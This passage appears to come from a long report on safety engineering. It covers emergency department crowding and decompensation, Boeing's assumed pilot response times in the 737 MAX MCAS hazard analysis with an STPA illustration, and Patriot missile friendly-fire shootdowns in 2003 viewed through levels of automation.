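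A veteran of Canadian emergency medicine told The Tyee (2025) that when he started his career "we never saw hallway medicine, ever". He had recently seen a patient in a toilet because there was no other space. Chilliwack General, a hospital in the same article, had run at 117 percent of capacity the year before. At that level, staff routinely plan to put patients in hallways and have to find other space for the next arrival.

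Cook and Rasmussen base their argument on cases and acknowledge that few studies have tracked over time how close a hospital is to its limits. They also note that a full hospital can be profitable, because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

### Resilience engineering's terms

Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities, which OpenAnesthesia, an educational site, lists as monitoring, learning, anticipation and responding. In the free fall case, the staff responded by moving patients out of equipped bays and putting others in chairs. Monitoring would have included knowing how many stretchers were left. A supervisor with time to anticipate could have looked at the four occupied critical care bays at 15:00 and asked where the next ventilated patient would go. Learning would mean changing the department afterwards so that it would start the next such evening with more room.

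David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, focuses on a unit's capacity for manoeuvre, which is the range of actions it can still take, such as opening a hallway space or calling in a nurse. As demand grows, the unit uses up these actions, and it is saturated when none remain. In *Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise*, Woods (2019) treats the risk of saturation as something people can monitor and manage before saturation happens.

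*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) uses "graceful extensibility" to mean the ability to stretch further when a surprise exceeds the plan. It separates this from two other common meanings of resilience. One is rebound, or getting back to normal after a shock, as the department had done by 22:00. The other is robustness, the ability to absorb a wider range of disruptions. A boarding unit with 43 places would have been more robust, since it could have taken every boarder that afternoon. The chairs by the nursing station and the decision to drop minor cases were attempts at graceful extensibility. A system with very little graceful extensibility is brittle, so it copes well up to its limit and then fails abruptly.

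Woods and Matthieu Branlat identified three ways adaptive systems tend to fail. In one, units work at cross-purposes, each doing what makes sense locally but making the whole system worse. In *Colliding Dilemmas*, Stephens, Woods and colleagues studied how an emergency department interacts with other hospital units that each manage their own reserve, and the doctor who holds on to an intensive care bed is an example of this pattern. Systems can also get stuck in behaviour that used to work. The surgeons who started operations before a bed was free were following a routine that suited a hospital with some slack, but they kept to it after the slack had gone. The third pattern, decompensation, concerns tempo most directly.

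### Decompensation

The term "decompensation" comes from medicine. When a patient bleeds internally, the heart beats faster and the blood vessels narrow, which keeps blood pressure close to normal. A nurse who watches only the pressure may think the patient is stable. Once the body can't compensate for any more blood loss, the pressure collapses. Bainbridge described a similar problem with automatic controllers, which can hide a developing fault until it is beyond control.

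An organisation decompensates in much the same way. Demand starts to exceed what it can handle, and people make up the difference with spare space, overtime or faster work. Results stay normal, so managers see no reason to send help. When people run out of ways to compensate, delays appear all at once. Help then takes effect slowly, because the staff also have to deal with the backlog and work out what they have missed.

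Suppose a department has eight spare places at 15:00 and takes in two more patients an hour than it can discharge or transfer. Extra staff need two hours to arrive, and then allow it to discharge or transfer three more patients an hour.

| Time | If the supervisor calls at 17:00 | If the supervisor calls at 19:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | 8 places spare | 8 places spare |
| 17:00 | 4 places spare | 4 places spare |
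| 19:00 | No places spare | No places spare |
| 21:00 | 2 places spare | 4 patients without a place |
| 23:00 | 4 places spare | 2 patients without a place |
| 01:00 | 6 places spare | No places spare |

Until 19:00 every patient gets a place at once, so a manager who tracks waiting times would see nothing wrong. Tracking the number of spare places would give four hours' warning. The supervisor should call for help when the number of places left equals the rate at which they are filling multiplied by the time help takes to arrive. Here that is 2 places an hour × 2 hours = 4 places. If places were filling at three an hour, the supervisor would have to call with six still free.

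This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that staff work at the same speed however crowded the department gets. In the free fall case, staff had to clear a path and move someone before they could treat each new critical patient. Crowding slows the work that would relieve it, so a supervisor should allow a larger reserve than the formula gives.

Calling early is hard to justify at the time. At 17:00 there are four empty places and nobody is waiting, so the call looks like an overreaction, and it will be one if arrivals slow down. Fire commanders face the same choice. They try to keep a crew in reserve, because more crews will arrive too late if commanders wait to request them until they are sure of the need.

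When patients accumulate gradually, there is also no obvious moment to change plans. Nemeth and colleagues note that hospitals prepare for mass casualties and natural disasters, but are reluctant to reorganise completely without an unambiguous external event. A bus crash that brings in six critical patients at once would be such an event. Six critical patients who arrive separately over four hours may need as many ventilators, but no single arrival is unusual enough for anyone to declare an emergency.

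### Reserves and early warning

A designer who accepts this theory would give the department reserve capacity that it does not use on ordinary days, and a rule for when to use it. Some emergency physicians want hospitals to keep inpatient bed occupancy below 90 percent. In a 400-bed hospital, that means at least 40 empty beds, nearly enough for the 43 boarders in the free fall case if the beds were of the right type. The difficulty is keeping the hospital from filling those beds with other patients.

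Queensland, Australia, dealt with that difficulty by law. From July 2016, many medical and surgical wards in its public hospitals had to have at least one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared 27 hospitals under the law with 28 others, using records of about 490,000 patients from before and after the change. The odds of death within 30 days of admission fell 11 percent in the hospitals with the minimum and did not change significantly in the rest. The researchers estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

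The Queensland study is some of the best evidence that slack in staffing helps, though the government chose the hospitals rather than assigning them at random. It also covers only ordinary wards in normal conditions. A nurse with four patients can probably take a fifth in a crisis more safely than a nurse with seven can take an eighth, but the study did not test this.

Pandemic data show more directly what happens near saturation. Sameer Kadri and colleagues examined 144,116 patients with COVID-19 in 558 American hospitals from March to August 2020. They ranked each hospital's months by caseload relative to its size. In the top 1 percent of these months, a patient's odds of dying were twice as high as in the less busy half, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. They estimated that nearly a quarter of the 25,344 deaths were potentially due to the strain on hospitals.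 This supports spending money to avoid saturation, but the study did not compare ways of doing so. The busiest hospitals may also have had patients who were sicker in ways the records did not capture.

How quickly a department recovers also depends on which reserves it used. According to Nemeth and colleagues, a department recovers quickly after borrowing clinicians from other duties, but needs days to return to normal after extending shifts or calling in doctors who have just finished being on call. If a second surge came during those days, the department would be less able to handle it than it was the first.

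Early warning requires a measure that changes before patients start to wait, such as the number of spare places or the number of overdue patient checks, which staff under pressure tend to postpone. AHRQ PSNet (2020), a US government patient safety site, describes a patient whom staff had correctly placed in the second most urgent of five triage categories. The patient waited a long time for a room, and nobody repeated the vital signs or reassessed the patient for more than five hours. A display that counted overdue checks across the department could show a supervisor that staff were falling behind even if every patient had a bed.

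### Borrowing from the neighbours

Woods argues that because resources are always limited, no unit can hold a large enough reserve by itself, so units must be able to lend capacity to one another. Hospitals can do this by moving admitted patients who are waiting in the emergency department for a bed to the hallways of inpatient wards. Fifteen extra patients are a serious problem for one emergency department, but 15 wards can take one each.

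Peter Viccellio and colleagues reported in 2009 on four years of this practice at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York. Of about 55,000 patients admitted through the emergency department, 2,042 went to a hallway on a ward. Of these, 1.1 percent died in hospital, compared with 2.6 percent of those who went to standard beds. The hospital sent only stable patients to hallways, which probably explains the difference. The result suggests that the practice is reasonably safe for carefully chosen patients. It does not show whether moving the boarders achieved its purpose of helping the emergency patients who got the freed space.

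Hospitals can also relieve each other by transferring patients. Felix Parker and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University calculated from 2020 data for New Jersey, Texas and Miami that hospitals would have needed at least 85 percent less emergency capacity if they had shared patients in the best possible way. This would have helped because some hospitals were overflowing while others nearby had empty beds. The researchers made the calculation after the fact, with software that optimized across every hospital at once, so a real coordinator would achieve less.

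To share patients, hospitals need to know who has room. Oregon tracks the number of patients in every hospital in the state in real time (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024). These figures depend on accurate reports from each unit, and they will miss a free bed that is falsely reported as "being cleaned". Sharing also helps less as the whole region fills up, because the region, like a solid hospital, runs out of spare beds to absorb new patients. A region that relies on sharing therefore still needs to keep some beds free.

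### Deciding in advance what to drop

The staff in the free fall case decided to stop treating patients whose illness was not life-threatening. Nemeth and colleagues call this a sacrifice decision, in which people abandon a lesser goal to protect a more important one. It was probably the right choice, but the staff made it when they had the least time to think about who would suffer.

Many hospitals have escalation policies that settle some of these choices beforehand. Back, Ross and colleagues explain in *Emergency Department Escalation in Theory and Practice* that departments use them when demand rises or capacity falls, for example because there are no beds for new admissions. A policy might state that the hospital stops planned admissions when six spare places are left, and that ward doctors come down to assess boarders when three are left. The policy works only if those people and beds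 are available at the time, so calling ward doctors achieves little when the wards are just as busy.

Overloaded hospitals usually postpone planned surgery. This frees capacity immediately, but they need spare capacity later to do the postponed operations. In 2020, the COVIDSurg Collaborative, an international group of surgeons, estimated that hospitals worldwide would cancel or postpone about 28 million operations during the 12 weeks of peak pandemic disruption, or 72 percent of those planned. That is nearly nine weeks of normal surgery, so a hospital that afterwards did 20 percent more than usual would need most of a year to catch up.

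Simulations suggest that hospitals can choose between several of these measures. In *Emergency Department Crowding*, Morrison and Wears found in a simplified model that a department could become more resilient either by loosening its limits on beds or by having staff who could cope better. *Put Em in the Hallway*, a simulation based on reports from emergency physicians and department heads, reproduces how departments keep adding hallway beds until more and more patients are outside the department's physical limits, and shows how fragile the hospital becomes. These models help explain how crowding causes more crowding, but their results depend on the modellers' assumptions.

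### Criticisms and replies

Critics object that nobody can measure resilience. Organisers of a National Academies workshop said that tools to apply resilience engineering to health care did not yet exist. Hollnagel had already published a general tool, the Resilience Analysis Grid, a set of questions about his four abilities. Hunte and Marsden describe how a crowded urban emergency department began to adapt it, mainly to prompt discussion and action. A grid like this can help a team find its weak points, but its scores remain a matter of opinion until somebody shows that departments with high scores cope better with surges. Son, Sasangohar and colleagues, in *Resilient performance of emergency department*, found many case studies in the field but little effort to generalise from them.

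Woods proposes measuring the remaining reserve, which seems more promising than an overall score. Spare places, how fast they fill and how long help takes to arrive can all be measured. But the reserve also includes things that are hard to count, such as a nurse's willingness to stay late, and staff may have reasons to understate their reserve.

A related objection is that resilience explains events only after they are over. In the free fall case nobody is known to have died, so the chairs and the dropped cases count as resilience. If a patient had died unnoticed in one of those chairs, the same actions would have counted as brittleness. Nemeth and colleagues claim the opposite, that the idea frees safety research from hindsight because it doesn't depend on counting adverse events. This is true only if researchers judge a department before they know how the evening ended. They could fix a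 warning level in advance, such as four spare places, and check over several months whether it predicts overload earlier than waiting times do. If decompensation is occurring, the reserve should shrink while results still look normal. Too little of this testing has been done so far to settle the matter.

The most serious objection is that praise for resilient staff lets hospitals avoid paying for enough of them. A National Academies report on emergency care describes a night when staff averted a meltdown but patients still got worse care than they should have. In 2026 Mission Local published a statement by Rosny Daniel, an emergency physician at the University of California, San Francisco. He wrote that he spent most of each shift apologising to patients and dealing with burnout, his own and his trainees', after treating people "in chairs, hallways, supply closets". Daniel did not want to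 be admired for treating patients in these places, which resilience engineers would recognise as a form of adaptation.

Researchers largely agree with Daniel about the cause. Nemeth and colleagues compare a hospital that cuts its reserves to a power station that doesn't pay for the acid rain it produces, because the hospital keeps the savings while others bear the consequences. In Woods's terms, a department that improvises every day has already used up the capacity it would need for a real surge. But a manager can accept the part of the theory that values adaptable staff and ignore the part that calls for spare beds, which cost much more. A hospital that trains its staff in resilience without giving them spare beds or backup staff still relies on the effort Daniel described.

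## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard analysis that relied on fast pilots

The pilots of an airliner with a control fault may have only seconds to respond. To judge how dangerous such a fault is, the manufacturer has to assume how quickly pilots will respond. For a new control function on the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed they would take three or four seconds. The function went wrong on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and all 346 people aboard the two aircraft died.

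### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they push the nose further up when it is already high. Boeing countered this partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was above a threshold.

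Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the angle of attack still read too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To stop MCAS permanently, pilots had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, which stick out near the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor wrongly read high, it could set off MCAS repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other equipment damaged an angle-of-attack sensor on a US aircraft.

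During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Indonesian investigators found that the new limit was much higher than the original safety assessment had specified, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019).

### The assumed response time

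Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by its worst likely effect, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. The usual limits are:

| Severity class | Effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control, less redundancy or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, possibly with a few serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
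| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure |

Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation "major" in the normal flight envelope, the range of conditions in routine flying. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the fault, counter it with ordinary control movements without exceptional skill or strength, immediately trim away any extra force on the control column, and follow memorised procedures. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

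The House committee gives the assumed response time as four seconds and traces it to FAA guidance on a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the electric motor drives the stabiliser towards its limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the certification, put the figure in the guidance at three seconds. It found no studies to support the guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer.

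In Boeing's own simulator tests in 2012, one pilot dealt with a runaway in about four seconds with a colleague's help. Another took more than 10 seconds and found the result catastrophic, because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the rating, since some pilots might not recognise the fault in time. Boeing settled on "hazardous" for the condition it had tested, and mentioned the 10-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about it.

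The 10-second test is weaker evidence than the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure suggests. The pilots were in a tightening turn, which is outside the normal envelope, and Boeing did not run the timed test in the routine conditions for which it rated the fault "major". Still, the result showed that one trained test pilot could take more than twice as long as another, and that the slower one could lose the aircraft.

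#### What the rating allowed

The "major" rating meant that Boeing did not have to connect MCAS to both sensors. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian report's conclusion that the rating also meant Boeing did not have to analyze the failure more rigorously.

The hazard analysis relied heavily on pilots responding quickly. Suppose the fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, as often as a "major" rating permits, and that a slow response destroys the aircraft. If one crew in 100 is too slow, there is a crash once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Meeting that limit would require that no more than one crew in 10,000 be too slow.

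Boeing's simulator tests also did not include a faulty sensor. Engineers only made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have, so the test pilots had none of the other warnings that a faulty sensor causes. Accounts differ on what else Boeing tested. The NTSB states that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after Boeing expanded MCAS. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed, or repeated activations.

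Boeing engineers had raised both problems. In December 2015 one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim inputs. When another engineer asked about this, a colleague replied that it was not a safety matter, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Engineers at a review meeting decided against a redesign, partly because a false reading would also set off other systems, such as the stall warning, and MCAS was "small in comparison". They therefore knew that several warnings could come at once, but took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS.

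### Three flights with the same fault

The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had the same fault on its previous flight, and the crew on that flight landed safely. The table draws on the NTSB and on KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
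| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | 59° |
| Warnings | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement, control feel light | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement, master caution |
| Length of first MCAS input | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Start of input to pilots' first use of trim | Not reported | About 11 seconds | About 12 seconds |
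| Cutout switches | Used after several inputs | Not used | Used after two inputs |
| Deaths | 0 | 189 | 157 |

The stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall. On the Lion Air accident flight it started as the nose lifted off the runway, because the captain's sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Within 40 seconds the crew also had warnings about the take-off configuration, the brakes, the airspeed and the altitude. The captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond. During this time the first officer was talking to air traffic control about altitude, heading and a place to hold.

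The crew had been dealing with the other warnings for almost two minutes when the flaps finished retracting and MCAS started. In 10 seconds it moved the stabiliser from 6.1 units to 3.8. The pilots trimmed for 5 seconds and got it back to 4.7, recovering less than half of the change.

Pilots may have pulled on the column before they touched the trim switches, so 11 or 12 seconds may overstate their reaction time. The first response also mattered less than Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in 6 minutes, about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered every input, but only partly towards the end. They never identified the fault as a runaway stabiliser, and their manuals did not mention MCAS.

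The crew on the previous day had more help, including an off-duty pilot in the cockpit who told them the aircraft was diving. The captain handed control to the first officer before he compared the instruments, which KNKT took as a possible sign that he knew about the aircraft's earlier problems and its newly replaced sensor. When the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back, the captain used the cutout switches. He turned the motor back on once, but the problem returned and he switched the motor off again. In the maintenance log he reported the airspeed and altitude warnings, but not the stick shaker or the cutout, so the next crew had no record of what had worked.

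After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told airlines to have pilots use the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser trim motor if the stabiliser moved nose-down without a command from them, and to leave the motor off. The Ethiopian crew correctly identified this procedure and used the switches after two MCAS inputs, but the aircraft was already hard to control. The stabiliser was still set nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. The pilots made two brief trim inputs, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

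Investigators disagreed about some of the causes. The Indonesian report also blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and the Florida company that supplied the sensor. In the Ethiopian case, the NTSB thinks a bird probably broke the sensor, and it objected that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments after Ethiopia's investigators left them out of their final report. Aviation Week criticised the Ethiopian report in *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

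### Leveson's account of accidents

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) attributes accidents to controls that fail to keep a system within safe limits. The cause can be a broken part, a command that is wrong for the situation, or two controllers that work against each other. A controller can be a pilot, software, a company or a regulator. It needs a goal, a way to act, feedback about what is happening, and a model of the process it controls. A person's model is their understanding of how the system works and what state it is in, while a program's model is the values and rules it uses to calculate commands.

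Much of the MAX case can be described as a mismatch between these models and the aircraft. Only one part had failed, but every controller acted on incomplete or false information. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack reading, which was false. The Lion Air pilots thought they had an airspeed problem and had never been told about MCAS. FAA engineers had only a limited description of MCAS because Boeing had presented it as a small change to an existing system and did not update some certification documents when it expanded the function.

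*Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (Stringfellow, 2010) applied the same idea to people and organisations. Stringfellow objected that existing methods mostly classify human errors, which does little to help engineers prevent them.

### STPA, worked on MCAS

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure, based on Leveson's account, for designers to use. The example below is a simplified illustration written with hindsight, not a published analysis.

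#### Losses, hazards and control structure

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, here deaths and the destruction of the aircraft, and then the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is a stabiliser so far nose-down that the pilots cannot hold the aircraft level. The corresponding safety constraint is that the pilots must always be able to hold it level.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. MCAS and the pilots both control the stabiliser. MCAS gets feedback from one sensor, while the pilots get it from instruments, the feel of the column and the movement of the trim wheel. Above them are the airline, which trains pilots and repairs aircraft, then Boeing and the FAA. The captain's log entry is also part of this structure, because the airline's mechanics learn about a fault from it.

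#### Unsafe control actions

Analysts then take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. STPA has four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | MCAS moves the nose down | Pilots trim the nose up |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No input when the angle of attack really is too high | No trim while MCAS pushes the nose down |
| Given when unsafe | Input when the angle is normal | Trim when the aircraft is close to a stall |
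| Too early, too late or out of order | Another input before the pilots have undone the last | Trim after the column has become too heavy, or cutout before trimming is complete |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Input continues after the angle is back to normal | Pilots release the switch before the stabiliser is back in position |

The third type concerns tempo most directly. Pilots can use the cutout switches too early. The stabiliser on a 737 also moves by itself in normal flight, so a crew that cut the motor at every movement would often lose electric trim for no reason. Pilots can also take the right actions in the wrong order. If they cut out the motor before they have finished trimming, as the Ethiopian crew did, they have to correct a badly placed stabiliser by hand.

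Analysts need a deadline to define "too late". Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time it activates and the pilots reverse 2.0 degrees of that. The stabiliser ends up 0.5 degrees further out after each activation, and 5 degrees out after ten. Two full activations with no response would also move it 5 degrees, and Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that this made the column too heavy to move. At one activation every 18 seconds, the pilots have about three minutes before they reach that point, even if they respond promptly each time. Real forces also depend on airspeed, but the example shows why analysts would miss this hazard if they set a deadline only for a single response.

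#### Causal scenarios

In the last step, analysts ask why each unsafe action might occur. Pilots might trim too late because the stick shaker and the airspeed warning lead them to a different checklist, because nobody told them about MCAS, or because they are used to seeing the trim wheel move. MCAS might push the nose down when the angle of attack is normal because its only sensor gives a wrong reading. The mechanics might return the aircraft to service with the fault because the captain did not record the stick shaker in the log.

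Each scenario suggests a design change. The software could compare both sensors, or act only once. The display could show pilots which action to take first. Boeing could also have run its simulator tests with all the warnings on.

Harrington (2025) argues in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* that engineers had analysed the aircraft's components, but hardly anyone had analysed the management that chose to fix an aerodynamic problem with software. She uses the MAX only as a motivating example, and her full analysis covers the oversight of over-the-counter medical tests in the United States.

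### Comparisons with older methods

The usual alternatives to STPA focus on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask what would happen if each component failed. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Leveson and John Thomas claim in their 2018 *STPA Handbook* that, in comparisons on real systems, STPA found everything the older methods found and many more scenarios, with less effort. Because they developed and promote the method, evidence from other researchers is more persuasive, but it is also more mixed. In a study published in 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply the three methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirement than the other two, but beginners took longer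 to use it. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues later compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results from both.

The MAX is weaker evidence for STPA than it first appears. Harrington describes FMEA as excellent at finding cases in which one broken component brings down a whole system, and MCAS's dependence on one sensor is such a case. Boeing's engineers had already noticed this dependence. The severity rating let it through, and an STPA team that also believed pilots would respond in four seconds might have accepted the same design. STPA's advantage would have been to draw attention to repeated inputs, conflicting warnings and missing information, none of which requires a second component to fail.

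### Limits of STPA

STPA assigns no probabilities, so an analysis might produce 200 scenarios without showing which ones are common enough to justify an expensive change. A regulator, meanwhile, may want evidence that a catastrophe will occur less than once in a billion hours. Supporters reply that nobody can give a meaningful probability for a design mistake in software. The MAX supports this reply to some extent, because the official numbers were only as reliable as their assumption about pilots. But designers still have to set priorities, and many will need a probability analysis for the hardware anyway.

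The results also depend on the analyst. An analyst who left the airline's mechanics out of the control structure would never find the scenario with the incomplete log. Larger diagrams reveal more of these problems but take longer to analyse, and the method has no clear rule for when to stop.

STPA also cannot determine how long a person will take. It prompts an analyst to write "pilots trim too late", but the analyst must get the deadline from flight mechanics and the likely response time from experiments with pilots. Harrington warns that analysts without training in human factors may miss important scenarios, and that engineers often think they need no such training because they are human themselves. She offers prompts based on research into how people notice, understand and decide. These could help an engineer consider whether a stick shaker would distract the pilots, but not estimate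 how many seconds it would delay them.

### What regulators changed

In September 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing and other manufacturers of US-certified airliners revisit any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. The manufacturers were to consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and change designs, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilot responses, and to set standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first.

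Congress addressed part of this problem in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which calls for safety assessments to use realistic pilot response times. The FAA revised its main rule on system safety assessments in 2024, and the accompanying guidance still lets manufacturers count on pilots to correct a fault if they can do so in the time available and without exceptional skill or strength. This is reasonable in principle. Nuclear plants also count on their operators in this way, but they have to demonstrate the response times with their own crews.

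Confirming by demonstration that fewer than one crew in 10,000 responds too slowly would take about 30,000 simulator trials without a slow response. Making a slow response less dangerous is more practical, and the FAA required this before it let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column alone. Pilots must also practise responding to the fault in a simulator.

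A bad sensor can still set off the stick shaker when the aircraft is not close to a stall. In 2022 Congress required the MAX to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Airlines must add both to the aircraft they already fly no later than three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, the largest version.

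## Patriot missile batteries: automatic firing with a human veto

The US Army has counted on the crews of its Patriot air defence batteries to veto automatic missile launches, much as Boeing counted on pilots to correct an automatic action within seconds. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three aircrew.

### Seconds to decide

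An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover 25 kilometres, while a ballistic missile descending at 1,500 metres a second takes about 17. The interceptor needs part of that time to reach the missile, so the defenders may have only a few seconds to identify the object and launch.

Patriot's computer tracks objects on radar, classifies them by flight path and other characteristics, and recommends or starts an engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

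John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a computer had little else to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were advised not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because people could not carry out the steps of such an engagement quickly enough. The Army left the war confident in the automatic mode and kept using it, though researchers later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit.

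### Approval, veto and levels of automation

A system that requires approval before action waits until a person agrees, as an AI coding agent may do before it runs a command. A system with a veto during action proceeds unless a person stops it. If the operator doesn't respond in time, the veto system's fallback is to launch, whereas the approval system's is to hold fire.

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, placed arrangements like these on a scale of ten levels. In simplified form:

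| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
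| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is roughly level 5 and its automatic mode level 6. The scale doesn't specify how long the veto period lasts, so systems with a two-second veto period and a ten-minute one both count as level 6.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scale, because a single number does not show which part of a job the machine has taken over. They split the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, and should judge each design first by its effect on the operator's workload, awareness and skill, then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

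Switching Patriot from automatic to semi-automatic mode lets the crew decide whether to fire, but the computer still does the analysis. An operator who approves a launch because the screen shows a missile is relying on the computer for the reason to fire.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system sent the object an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, so they launched.

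Other information could have corrected the mistake, but none of it reached the crew:

- The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. It had passed a check before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any request during the flight.
- Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded these codes into the battery's equipment.
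- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover models from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

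The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The longer figure has better support, because the British inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and American witness statements, while Hawley mentions the shorter one in passing and may be counting from a later moment. FlightGlobal also reports just under a minute, and says the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks.

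The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that believed the symbol would have thought that waiting let a missile get closer. The US military found that the crew had followed their procedures and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

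### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Some units therefore left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala. Hawley attributes the report to electromagnetic interference and thinks there was no missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The interceptor, searching for its target with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

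The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account from US Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which labelled the jet's path a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. The batteries and the centre grew more confident with each other's reports, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

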